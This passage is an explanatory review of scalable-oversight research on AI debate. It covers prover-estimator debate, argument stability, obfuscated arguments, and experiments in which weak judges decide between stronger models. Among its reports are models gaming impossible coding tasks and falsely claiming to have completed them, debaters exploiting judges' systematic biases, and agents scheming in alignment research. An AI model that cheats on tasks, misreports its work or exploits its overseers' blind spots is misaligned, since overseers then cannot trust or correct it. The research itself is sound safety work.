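| 20% for repair, 100% for each crack | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 20% for repair, 29% for each crack | 0.2 | 0 | 6.4 | 6.6 |

In the second row, Bob lies about the repair and then tells the truth about the cracks, so his numbers contradict each other. In the third row, he keeps his numbers consistent, because three independent chances of 29% give about a 20% chance of at least two cracks. But the judge sees a crack that Bob called unlikely. He loses more the longer he keeps lying, because the multiplier grows. His best strategy is to be honest from the start, which leaves Alice with a reward of 1.

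### Why an obfuscated argument earns nothing

Now suppose that the bridge has 100 rivets. When an engineer strikes it with a hammer, the sound shows that exactly one rivet is loose, but not which one. Alice falsely claims that every rivet is tight, and the judge can examine only one. In an ordinary debate, Bob would have to guess which rivet is loose, and he would be right one time in 100.

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator gives Alice's claim a probability of 0%. He gives each rivet a 99% chance of being tight and specifies that exactly one is loose, so his numbers are consistent. Alice can still choose a rivet and say that 99% is too low. She gains 0.09 the 99 times in 100 that she is right and loses 8.91 the other time, so her average gain is zero. Predicting that 99% is too high does no better. If she had told the truth about the bridge, she would have received the opening reward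 of 1.

The general proof constructs probabilities for Bob that Alice cannot distinguish from the truth. This is like a weather forecaster facing a critic who can recognise only a few patterns in the sky. The forecaster does not need to know whether it will rain tomorrow, as long as, on days with each pattern the critic recognises, it rains as often as the forecasts imply. The critic then cannot predict whether the next forecast will be too high or too low.

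To find such probabilities for Bob, the proof starts with all possible answers equally likely. Whenever one of Alice's tests separates Bob's probabilities from the truth on average, the proof adjusts them in the direction the test indicates. A standard result about this method, called online gradient descent, limits how many adjustments are necessary. Each adjustment uses one of Alice's own tests, so Bob can calculate the final probabilities by consulting her a limited number of times and can match her without doing vastly more work than she does.

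This proves that a good strategy for Bob exists but doesn't give a procedure for finding it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could run the proof's construction, because each adjustment requires the true answers. Training would have to find the strategy some other way. The upper limit on Bob's work also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split. With nine subclaims, one factor in that limit is 2^27, or about 134 million. Bob may need far less work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

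The guarantee also applies to Alice's average reward over many questions. A dishonest Alice can still win a particular debate, so one result does not prove that her answer was true. The protocol is meant to train Alice to answer truthfully, and the verdict is the answer she gives after training.

### What makes an argument stable

Honest arguments can also earn almost no reward. Suppose all 100 rivets are tight and Alice says so. Bob claims to know that exactly one is loose, so he again gives her claim a 0% chance of being true and each rivet a 99% chance of being tight. The judge examines one rivet and finds it tight, which earns Alice a total of 0.09. She would have earned 1 if Bob had been honest, so lying helps him. The error in his main claim was enormous, but he divided it among so many rivets that checking any one of them could reveal only a little of it.

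To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require stability. An argument is ρ-stable if the probability Bob implies for the wrong conclusion is at most ρ × ε whenever he gives each subclaim, taken alone, at most a probability ε of having the wrong truth value. This bound must hold however his errors on the subclaims depend on one another. If ρ is small, Bob must make a large error on at least one subclaim to lie about the conclusion.

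Suppose that an argument has nine subclaims and Bob is never off by more than 1% on any of them.

| What the conclusion needs | Subclaims that are true | ρ | Largest possible error in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority of the nine | 9 | 1.8 | 1.8% |
| A majority of the nine | 6 | 3 | 3% |
| A majority of the nine | 5 | 5 | 5% |
| All nine | 9 | 9 | 9% |

If a claim is decided by a majority of nine subclaims, all of them true, the result is wrong only if at least five are judged wrongly, so Bob has to put a lot of error into each. If a proof needs every step, one wrong step is enough to break it, so Bob can spread a small error across all the steps. A majority of five true subclaims to four false ones is not much safer than such a proof, because getting any of the five wrong changes the result.

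An honest Alice is safe from such lies if the multiplier r is at least ρ. For the bridge with 100 rivets, this means multipliers of 100 and 10,000. If Bob gives each rivet 99%, Alice gains 100 from the judge's decision, so his lie no longer benefits him. But Bob then needs to be extremely precise when Alice lies. If she can predict an error of a tenth of a percentage point in his estimate for one rivet, she gains 10, which is ten times the reward for telling the truth.

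The theorem expresses the reward for honesty as a share of the last round's multiplier. In a tree with d levels, Alice can guarantee herself a share of 1/ρ^(d+1) by telling the truth. A tree with six levels and nine subclaims in each split has 531,441 leaf judgments. If all nine subclaims are true and each claim needs only a majority of them, her share is about 1/61. If each claim needs all nine, her share is about one in 4.8 million, and the judge would be more likely to find a single flaw by checking leaves at random.

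Suppose at most a fraction ε of questions lack a stable argument, and Alice cannot answer all the subclaims for at most another ε. At equilibrium, where Alice chooses a strategy first and Bob responds to it, she then answers less than 5ε of all questions incorrectly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice during training, so that he has time to respond. Both players also have to be close to their best strategies, within ε/ρ^(d+1) of the last multiplier. For a long argument that needs every step, that allows almost no error in training.

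Stability is necessary only for completeness. If Alice has a true answer but only unstable arguments for it, the protocol rejects them along with the false arguments that look like them. But she needs only one stable argument, and training gives her a reason to look for one.

### Independent evidence

The 2025 version of the paper also proved that stable arguments exist whenever there is enough independent evidence. Suppose checking an answer requires several human judgments, and each judgment has s further questions bearing on the same point. Each answer to these questions must almost always be right, even given the answers to all the others. If s is large enough, replacing each judgment with a majority vote over its s questions then produces a stable argument. This is von Neumann's method again, and the required s grows exponentially with the depth of the tree.

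The difficulty is knowing whether evidence is independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that questioning the human judges cannot show whether it is. Someone has to know how the evidence came about, or the debaters have to argue about that too.

This theorem relied on a definition of stability that was later found to cause an error in the main proof. The original definition limited Bob's error on each subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones. The 2026 definition limits only his error on each subclaim taken alone. This matters because Bob can make his errors occur together. In the example of the three cracked supports, if he gives each an independent 10% chance of being sound, the chance that at least two are sound is 2.8%. If he instead gives each pair a 5% chance that only those two are sound, each support still has a 10% chance, but the chance that at least two are sound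 rises to 15%.

Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and joined the paper as authors. The revision no longer includes the theorem that enough independent evidence makes errors shrink at every level, which does not carry over to the new definition. Under that definition, even a majority over thousands of true subclaims has a ρ of almost 2, because Bob can treat independent evidence as if it could all fail together. Such arguments are still much more stable than long proofs.

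### Barnes's objections

In 2025, Barnes commented on the post in which Brown-Cohen and Irving presented the protocol. She was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She found the paper's title a bit misleading and believed the authors were going to change it. The revised paper keeps the title, though its abstract claims only to mitigate the problem.

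Her main objection was that prover-estimator debate does not solve the examples in the 2020 report. She had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness, because a judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is recognising the honest arguments among them. The honest physics arguments were long, and a single error could make them fail. That makes them unstable, so the protocol would reject them too.

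She also thought the stability requirement was very strong. The definition at the time required the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error in its subclaims. This excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, including every proof that needs all its steps. The new definition allows errors to accumulate, but the reward for honesty then shrinks so quickly that the change helps little with long proofs.

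Jacob Pfau, who has written with Irving about debate, asked Barnes why she did not consider the result a larger advance. He suggested that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments had not realised that such arguments threaten only completeness, and that the result should matter a great deal to those people. Before the protocol, an obfuscated argument could defeat an honest Bob in a recursive debate. Pfau also asked whether Barnes thought the result on efficient strategies for Bob was too weak to be useful in practice. Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment.

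How often true answers have stable arguments is still an open question. Barnes thought it plausible that the debaters in her experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she also thought it was easy to find true answers that lack stable arguments. For example, a model may learn to translate a language just by reading a lot of it, and identify a correct translation without having any argument for it that a person could follow.

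Pfau proposed testing this with questions about mathematical proofs. The debaters would see a textbook's proof of a theorem, and the judge, who could not see it, would decide whether it uses a certain other theorem. A dishonest debater could present a different, equally correct proof. To win, the honest debater would have to show which proof a textbook would be likely to use, and Pfau did not know what independent evidence for that would look like. Barnes hoped for a protocol that can detect when an argument follows the debaters' own understanding closely enough that they would know where to look for a flaw. Such a protocol could accept the primality proof and still reject the argument about factors.

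### What Alice and Bob have to know

Irving added that an argument has to be compact as well as stable, and that Alice has to know the correct answer to every subclaim that could come up, a condition the paper calls A-provability. Without this condition, stability would be easy to achieve but useless. Mathematicians can rewrite a computation so that one error affects a large share of the values in it. This provides plenty of evidence for each claim, but Alice may have no practical way to calculate those values.

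Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Suppose she loosened rivet 57 herself. She claims every rivet is tight, and Bob again gives each one a 99% chance of being tight. She then chooses rivet 57 and says 99% is too high. The judge finds the rivet loose, and Alice gains 8.91 for exposing the flaw in her own false claim, almost nine times what she would have earned by telling the truth.

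Irving replied that the protocol assumes Alice and Bob can draw on the same knowledge, a condition he called "B knows what A knows". In the proof, Bob meets this condition by consulting Alice. In practice, both could be copies of one model, as in the 2018 proposal, and Bob could see Alice's thoughts or what she has read. Irving thought Alice should then be unable to hide things from Bob. He did not expect the guarantee to hold if Alice is a stronger or very different model, because she could use arguments that Bob cannot defend against.

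### A first test with trained models

Little evidence exists on whether training finds the strategies the theorem describes. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report what they call the first complete test. They trained one copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, as the prover and another as the estimator, using questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Larger models decided whether claims at the end of a debate were true. Training lasted up to 100 rounds, updating the estimator in every round and the prover in every fifth.

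The models did not become reliably truthful. They settled into exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or into exchanges that conveyed no useful information. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability, and the scoring program recorded this as a perfect score. Guan and Hou conclude that lack of scale is not the only problem, because incentives that favour honesty at equilibrium do not ensure that training reaches that equilibrium.

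This is a real gap in the theory, but their experiment is weak evidence that the protocol fails. A model this small may be unable to split a difficult question sensibly, and they tested only one size, so they cannot rule out scale as the cause. The training also departed from the protocol's rules. It rewarded the estimator for accurate probabilities instead of making its gains equal the prover's losses, and it rewarded the prover using a looser measure of whether it exposed the estimator's errors and reached correct answers. To meet the stability requirement, Guan and Hou took a majority vote among several checks of each final claim. The vote makes the final judgments more reliable, but an argument that depends on every one of its claims remains just as unstable.

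## Systematic errors in the overseers' own judgments

Zhang and colleagues note that formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as correct by definition, so the proofs don't cover cases where people are wrong. The harm from a judge's mistakes depends on whether a debater can predict them.

Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses, all of them fair. Alice says so, Bob denies it, and Bob chooses one clause for the judge to read. The judge is right 99% of the time.

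If the judge's errors are random, she might misjudge any clause. Bob can't predict which one, so he wins 1% of the time whichever clause he picks. A majority vote among three such judges reduces this to about 0.03%.

If the judge's errors are systematic, the same ten clauses wrongly look unfair to her every time, perhaps because they contain an old legal phrase that sounds sinister. Bob can then win every debate by picking one of the ten, even though she is right about 99% of clauses chosen at random. Adding judges who dislike the same phrase doesn't help.

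Alice can also exploit the judge if she chooses how to split up the question. She can defend a false claim by arranging her argument so that the false part is one the judge will accept, as with the number 91 in the prime-counting game.

An overseer has to be extremely accurate to leave a debater no errors to exploit. If she is wrong about 1% of leaf judgments, scattered at random, almost every tree with 1,000 leaves contains at least one misjudged leaf. For 99% of such trees to contain none, she could be wrong about only one leaf in 100,000. The debaters don't have to know her weaknesses at the start of training, because a model rewarded for winning will repeat whatever wins.

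*Cognitive Science*, another research agenda from the AI Security Institute, lists sources of systematic error in people who rate AI outputs, including prior beliefs, limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. It suggests testing whether raters do better if they discuss their answers, take more time or give less weight to answers they are unsure of. Giving unsure answers less weight would help if the judge felt uneasy about the ten clauses, but not if she felt certain. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, counts biased and context-sensitive judgment among five bottlenecks in human supervision, and argues that researchers have studied the cognitive side of these judgments far too little.

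### A judge who believes pleasant claims

In the comments under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post on prover-estimator debate, Charlie Steiner raised a simple case in which people always rate claims with a positive tone as probable and those with a negative tone as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue, while Bob must supply the probabilities. Steiner wondered whether Bob could defend himself by predicting the judge's probability and giving that. But the judge's probabilities don't have to be consistent, so Alice can catch Bob either disagreeing with the judge or contradicting himself.

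For example, suppose the original claim is that a reactor is 99% reliable. Alice can restate it as "the reactor runs without a leak on 99 days out of 100", which 80% of judges would accept, or equivalently as "the reactor leaks on one day out of 100", which only 40% would accept. The table shows Bob's average loss with the multipliers of 3 and 9 from the bridge example.

| Bob's probability for the original claim | Alice's wording | Bob's loss if he then matches the judges | Bob's loss if he keeps his number |
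|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Pleasant | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 60% | Unpleasant | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 80% | Unpleasant | 1.2 | 3.6 |

Alice can exploit any opening number because she chooses the wording after seeing it. She profits this way whether or not the claim about the reactor is true, so training would reward her for finding phrases that sway people.

Irving's reply placed the problem in the full computation and offered Bob no defence. He called it a big issue but thought a protocol might still help by tolerating certain kinds of systematic error. He was especially worried about AI safety research, because many organisations plan to use scalable oversight for it and "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

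### Arguments that survive wrong answers

Ten wrong answers matter less if the question is whether most of the 1,000 clauses are fair. Alice can concede the ten clauses the judge misreads and still win. In May 2025, Irving and a colleague at the AI Security Institute proposed a protocol that forces Alice to rely on arguments that hold even if the judge makes a few errors.

In the debate, one debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, argues that it is false. The assumption is that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly and that nobody knows which ones. Designers would have to deal separately with any errors they already know about.

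1. The designers choose a distribution of questions, which specifies what people might have to answer and how often each question comes up.
2. Bob marks the questions on which he wants to overrule people. The marked questions may make up at most a fraction ε of the distribution.
3. Alice and Bob debate as usual. If the debate reaches an unmarked question, the human answer stands.
4. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob writes the answer himself, and it can be anything he likes.

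If Alice's claim is false, Bob can mark exactly the questions that people get wrong and fill in the right answers, so the debate runs as if people never made mistakes. But Bob can also use his marks dishonestly against a true claim, so Alice needs an argument that holds up whichever answers he changes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, she can win if and only if such an argument exists.

The drawback is that Alice can no longer establish many true claims. Suppose the questions are about the 1,000 clauses, all equally common, and ε is 1%. Bob may mark ten clauses, and he needs to change only one answer to defeat the claim that every clause is fair. Asking 15 differently worded questions about each clause and taking the majority doesn't save the claim. Bob may then mark 150 of the 15,000 questions, and he needs only eight to control the majority on one clause. With ε at 1%, an argument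 that depends on every one of its parts can withstand Bob only if it has about 50 parts or fewer.

A commenter on the proposal gave another reason for pessimism. He imagined replacing the human with a device that reports whether a computer program will ever stop, then holding a debate about one program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob can mark them all. Alice then wins only if she can prove her answer without the device. Human judgments on a narrow subject have the same problem. If questions about reactors make up 0.5% of the distribution and ε is 1%, Bob can overrule people on every question about reactors.

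The choice of distribution also matters for safety, because the questions people normally face may be very different from those that trained debaters end up putting to them. The judge of the contract misjudges 1% of all clauses but every clause Bob shows her, so a low error rate on ordinary questions is not enough. Designers could instead use the questions trained debaters ask, which they can observe, but they would then have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly, even after training has rewarded the debaters for finding exceptions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, relies on a similar assumption about the questions people actually judge. Measuring ε on such questions is a further problem.

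Bob also can't write out all his marks, because there are too many possible questions. Instead, the designers save a copy of Bob, named Cliff, and ask him whether to overrule people on a given question. Cliff returns to his saved state after every answer, so he stays consistent. The designers can also test him on a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't overrule people too often. But Cliff has to work out in advance which human errors might matter, and that could be very hard. If Bob has limited ability, the protocol can protect only against errors that he can describe efficiently.

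The protocol can't fix the bias in Steiner's example because it assumes that errors are rare, and tone affects people's answers to a large share of questions.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) also restricts Alice to stable arguments. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says 66 do and the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of them, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding a mistake by picking one of the 66 at random. If she says only 50 do, one mistake is enough to overturn the claim, and Bob can win by pointing out how sensitive her argument is.

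The theorem still treats human judgments as correct. In practice, the rule would protect against a few scattered mistakes about papers, but not against a judge who trusts everything in a famous journal, if 17 of the 66 papers appeared there. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) has a similar limit. In one of its tests, a model guesses a handwritten digit from many random, incomplete views, and the majority guess is taken as the answer. This works well if only a few views mislead the model, but a badly written 7 may look like a 1 in most of them.

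Random errors also become a problem when the judge has to decide many debates. If every argument in Li and colleagues' protocol splits three times in the way described, a single debate is guaranteed only a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer. Raising this to 99% takes 293 debates. If a single loss counts as being caught, an honest Alice needs the judge to be right in all 293. A judge who is right 99% of the time has only about a 5% chance of doing this. If three judges vote on each final question and their errors are independent, the chance rises to about 92%. Alice can survive systematic errors without such votes if she can predict them and her argument is robust enough for her to concede the points the judge would get wrong.

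### Confirmation bias in oversight

A judge may also favour an answer because she knows which system gave it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, ran two experiments in which people checked answers from a model they knew was usually but not always right. The questions had two possible answers and covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. The model was right 75% of the time in both experiments, so always agreeing with it would have scored 75%.

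In the preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, first alone and then after a free conversation with GPT-3.5. Half also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

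| Experiment | Help from the model | People's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | Conversation | 69% |
| Preliminary | Conversation and arguments for both answers | 73% |
| Main | Its answer | 74% |
| Main | Its answer and research questions | 73% |

Neither kind of extra help significantly improved overall accuracy. In the preliminary experiment, people who only had a conversation did significantly worse than the model alone. Recchia and colleagues ran the main experiment in two waves, and in the first wave people with research questions did slightly but significantly worse than those without. Experts who examined the research questions for the answers GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of those questions were likely to point a non-expert towards the right answer.

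Reading both arguments did help when the model was wrong, but not enough to raise overall accuracy. Recchia and colleagues' extended version of *Confirmation bias* (2025) suggests why. People who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer, but showed no clear sign of getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. They seem to have trusted the model less in general, which lowers accuracy when the model is right.

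Each of the 192 people in the preliminary experiment faced one question that the model had previously got wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly. In 20 of these cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the right answer from several replies.

In the main experiment, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after checking it online, even when it was wrong. Many wrote that they had found nothing to contradict it. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias. But some increase in confidence would be reasonable, because if a source is usually right and a search that might have exposed a mistake finds none, the answer is somewhat more likely to be correct. People's confidence also rose less when the model was wrong, so their research did provide some information. However, 20 minutes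 online was often too little to uncover a mistake in law or surgery, and in those cases finding nothing should have raised their confidence very little.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed conversations from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues. On factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when people asked the model nothing. These results cast doubt on the idea that people could find a model's mistakes by questioning it, which the experiment had seemed to support because people working with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone.

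This fits a much simpler strategy, in which people answer the questions they know and trust the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions, and the model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question. The person gets 20% right from memory and another 56% by trusting the model on the rest. The total of 76% beats the model, even though the person hasn't detected any of its mistakes. If a newer model also knows everything the person knows, the advantage disappears.

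The length of the conversations doesn't prove that people used this strategy, because harder questions may have led to longer conversations. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the strategy may explain some of the gain. They found no such pattern in the other half of the 2022 experiment, where people had five minutes to answer questions about a long story and could rarely have known the answer themselves.

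Their experiments provide little evidence about debate, because nobody could watch two models answer each other's arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for human judges, using debates about scientific and technological discoveries. A debate can also remove one source of bias by hiding which answer the model prefers, but this may be impossible in some important cases. For example, someone judging whether a model is telling the truth about being safe already knows what the model claims.

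### Research that looks right to its reviewers

AI safety research combines several of these problems. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan to have AI agents do much of this research. The agents would help produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next, more capable agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if none of the agents tries to sabotage the research.

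One argument concerns fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. Others are hard because human judgment about them is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model reveals about a much more capable one. If agents learn these harder tasks from human feedback, they learn to produce work that looks right to people. Training removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are mostly ones that reviewers miss.

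Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would think to look for. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents can produce far more research than people have time to review, and some of their arguments may be too unfamiliar for people to follow.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that human scientists make systematic errors too. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But a mistaken safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before any experiment reveals the mistake.

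As evidence that current models make errors in complex work, they note that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks 29% of the time. The tasks were impossible by design, so anyone who knew this could recognise a claim of success as false, and the figures therefore do not show that reviewers would miss the errors. The argument about undetected errors depends more on how training from human feedback works than on these examples.

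A reviewer can reach a wrong verdict from correctly reported results if she treats papers that share an assumption as independent. Suppose she starts out thinking that an agent is as likely to be scheming as not, then reads ten papers, each reporting a result that is three times as likely if the agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 3^10, or 59,049 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.002%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and she still thinks there is a 10% chance that the theory is false. If it is false, the results are not evidence either way, and the probability of scheming is still 50%. The overall probability is then about 5%, roughly 3,000 times higher than if the papers were independent.

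Such connections are easy to miss. Papers may share a method, the agents that wrote them may share training data, and the people who reviewed them may share a bias. Checking the papers in pairs is not enough because, as Bowkis and colleagues note, a group can be connected even if no two members are. For example, the results of two fair coin tosses and whether they match are independent in pairs, but any two of them determine the third.

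Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing oversight protocols do not handle correlated evidence satisfactorily. Amplification and debate also assume that someone can judge each small piece of a problem correctly, but experts may disagree about the fuzzy pieces. The paper, whose co-authors include the debate researchers Irving and Pfau, does not dismiss decomposition. It can still help if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often they are in safety research.

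Prover-estimator debate partly answers the criticism about correlated evidence, because Bob can make his probability for one subclaim depend on whether earlier ones are true. He can say, for example, that if one of the ten papers is wrong, the others probably are too. But this only helps if someone already knows the papers are connected. A judge who wrongly thinks they are independent would find odds of 59,049 to 1 consistent and might penalise Bob for being more cautious.

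Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing new protocols on tasks that experts can judge and non-experts cannot, or on finished research too recent for a model to have learned about. In another test, one team would hide errors in a collection of papers and a second team would try to find them with help from AI agents.

They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check. A second agent would read only these studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and the first agent's score would depend on how accurate those predictions were. This would leave fewer connections for people to trace. But if the original papers all relied on the same false theory, the first agent would score well by reproducing their mistaken conclusions.

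## How accurately weak judges decide debates in experiments

Researchers can measure how often a judge's mistakes lead to a wrong verdict by holding debates about questions whose answers they already know. The test is useful only if the judge lacks something the debaters have. This may be information, such as a story only the debaters can read, or skill, as when stronger models argue before a weaker one and all of them see the same question. The researchers then compare the judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy alone or after a consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer.

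The comparison between debate and consultancy depends on how the consultant's answer is chosen. Researchers usually make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant is right 50% of the time. In open consultancy, the consultant defends the answer it chose. If that answer is right 75% of the time, a judge who always believes the consultant is also right 75% of the time. Debate can therefore lead to more accurate verdicts than consultancy with assigned answers without improving on open consultancy.

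### Debates about a hidden text

Irving and colleagues' 2018 paper included a small debate experiment with a weak judge. Two models saw an image of a digit, such as a 5. One argued that it was a 5 and the other that it was a 6, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a weaker model. According to Quanta Magazine, the judge named the digit correctly 89% of the time after six rounds, compared with about 59% when it saw random pixels.

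Later experiments used long stories and hard comprehension questions. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer the questions. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge. Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies when people did the arguing, but not when language models did.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did find a clear gain in judge accuracy from model debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models read a science-fiction story, and each defended one of two answers for three rounds. They could quote the story, and a program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. The judge never saw the story and was told to trust only verified quotations.

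| Judge | Alone | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between judging without the story and judging with it.

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by having them write up to 16 versions of an argument and having another model, which had not seen the story, pick the most convincing one. The judge became more accurate with more persuasive debaters and less accurate with more persuasive consultants. Persuasiveness helped debaters more when they had the right answer, but it helped consultants more when they had the wrong one. These results support the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when the opponent can quote the text.

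Human judges who could question the debaters between rounds were no more accurate than those who only read the debate. Judges' confidence was a useful sign of their accuracy. Those who only read the debate were at least 75% confident in 65% of cases, and they were right in 94% of those. Most mistakes came in debates where the honest debater argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations, so better debaters might raise accuracy further.

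Experiments that hide a text from the judge are close to the best case for debate. The judge can reason as well as the debaters but lacks a few facts, which an honest debater can supply in a few quotations that a program has checked. Khan and colleagues expect that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was correct.

### Debates in which the judge sees the whole question

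Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to mathematics, programming, logic and questions involving images. When judges could see everything the debaters saw, they were not consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered the question without it. Debate could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judging debates may be unfamiliar to models trained mostly to answer questions directly.

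In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps weak judges. In their experiments, a strong model, the proposer, wrote a program or solved a logic puzzle. A copy of the same model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. After further speeches from both, a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers compared debate with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its answer without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with grids. The researchers could check every answer automatically.

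The judges' scores are macro-F1, the average of their F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. F1 combines two things: how many of the answers a judge puts in a category belong there, and how many of the answers that belong there the judge finds. Macro-F1 penalises a judge for accepting everything. If three quarters of the proposer's answers are correct, a judge who accepts all of them is 75% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 43%, because it finds none of the incorrect ones.

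The table shows the gain from debate in macro-F1 points and how often the judge checked the answer itself in a sample of its correct decisions.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked (consultancy, debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
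| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Programs | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same experiments, Elasky and colleagues summarise this as a capability threshold that the judge must reach. The paper reports, more specifically, that how well a judge solved the problems alone did not predict whether debate would help it. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 13% of the puzzles and gained 14 points from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and gained almost nothing.

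Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge checks the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. They treat this as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. Both conditions held in the three pairings where debate helped, and the judge's score came within three points of the critic's. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once a critic took part. Because both conditions failed together, the experiments cannot show whether failing only one is enough to make a debate useless.

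In one successful debate, the task was to build a tree (a branching network) with n points, where the sizes of all its subtrees had to add up to s. A point's subtree is the point and everything below it. The proposer's program rejected a request only if s was smaller than n. Without a critic, the judge ran through the problem's examples and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, so a request for three points and a total of three is impossible. The judge then worked out the minimum itself, tried the example and rejected the program.

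In one failed debate, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong result when n was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote out a table of checks that wrongly gave the program a special rule for zero, and confidently dismissed the objection. The critic had already pointed out the flaw, so a longer debate would not have given the judge any missing information.

Where debate helped, it mainly reduced the share of incorrect answers that judges accepted, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Judges rejected correct answers about as often as before. The size of the gain depends partly on how the judge's instructions are worded. With simpler instructions, the larger Qwen pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0, mostly because the judge did better after consultancy.

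Later rounds of argument made almost no difference to the judges' decisions. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the proposer's answer and the critic's first message reached the same decision as judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. So these experiments mainly show the value of one independent critique. The critic was also free to agree with the proposer and had no reason to lie. A judge that simply copied this critic's opinion would be as accurate as the critic, but would have no protection against a dishonest one.

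A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge?* noted that each judge was paired with debaters from the same model family. This may help the judge follow the argument, but it may also make the critic miss the same errors as the judge. The reply to the comment said the second effect was more likely and promised tests with debaters and judges from different families.

### People and models that start with a belief

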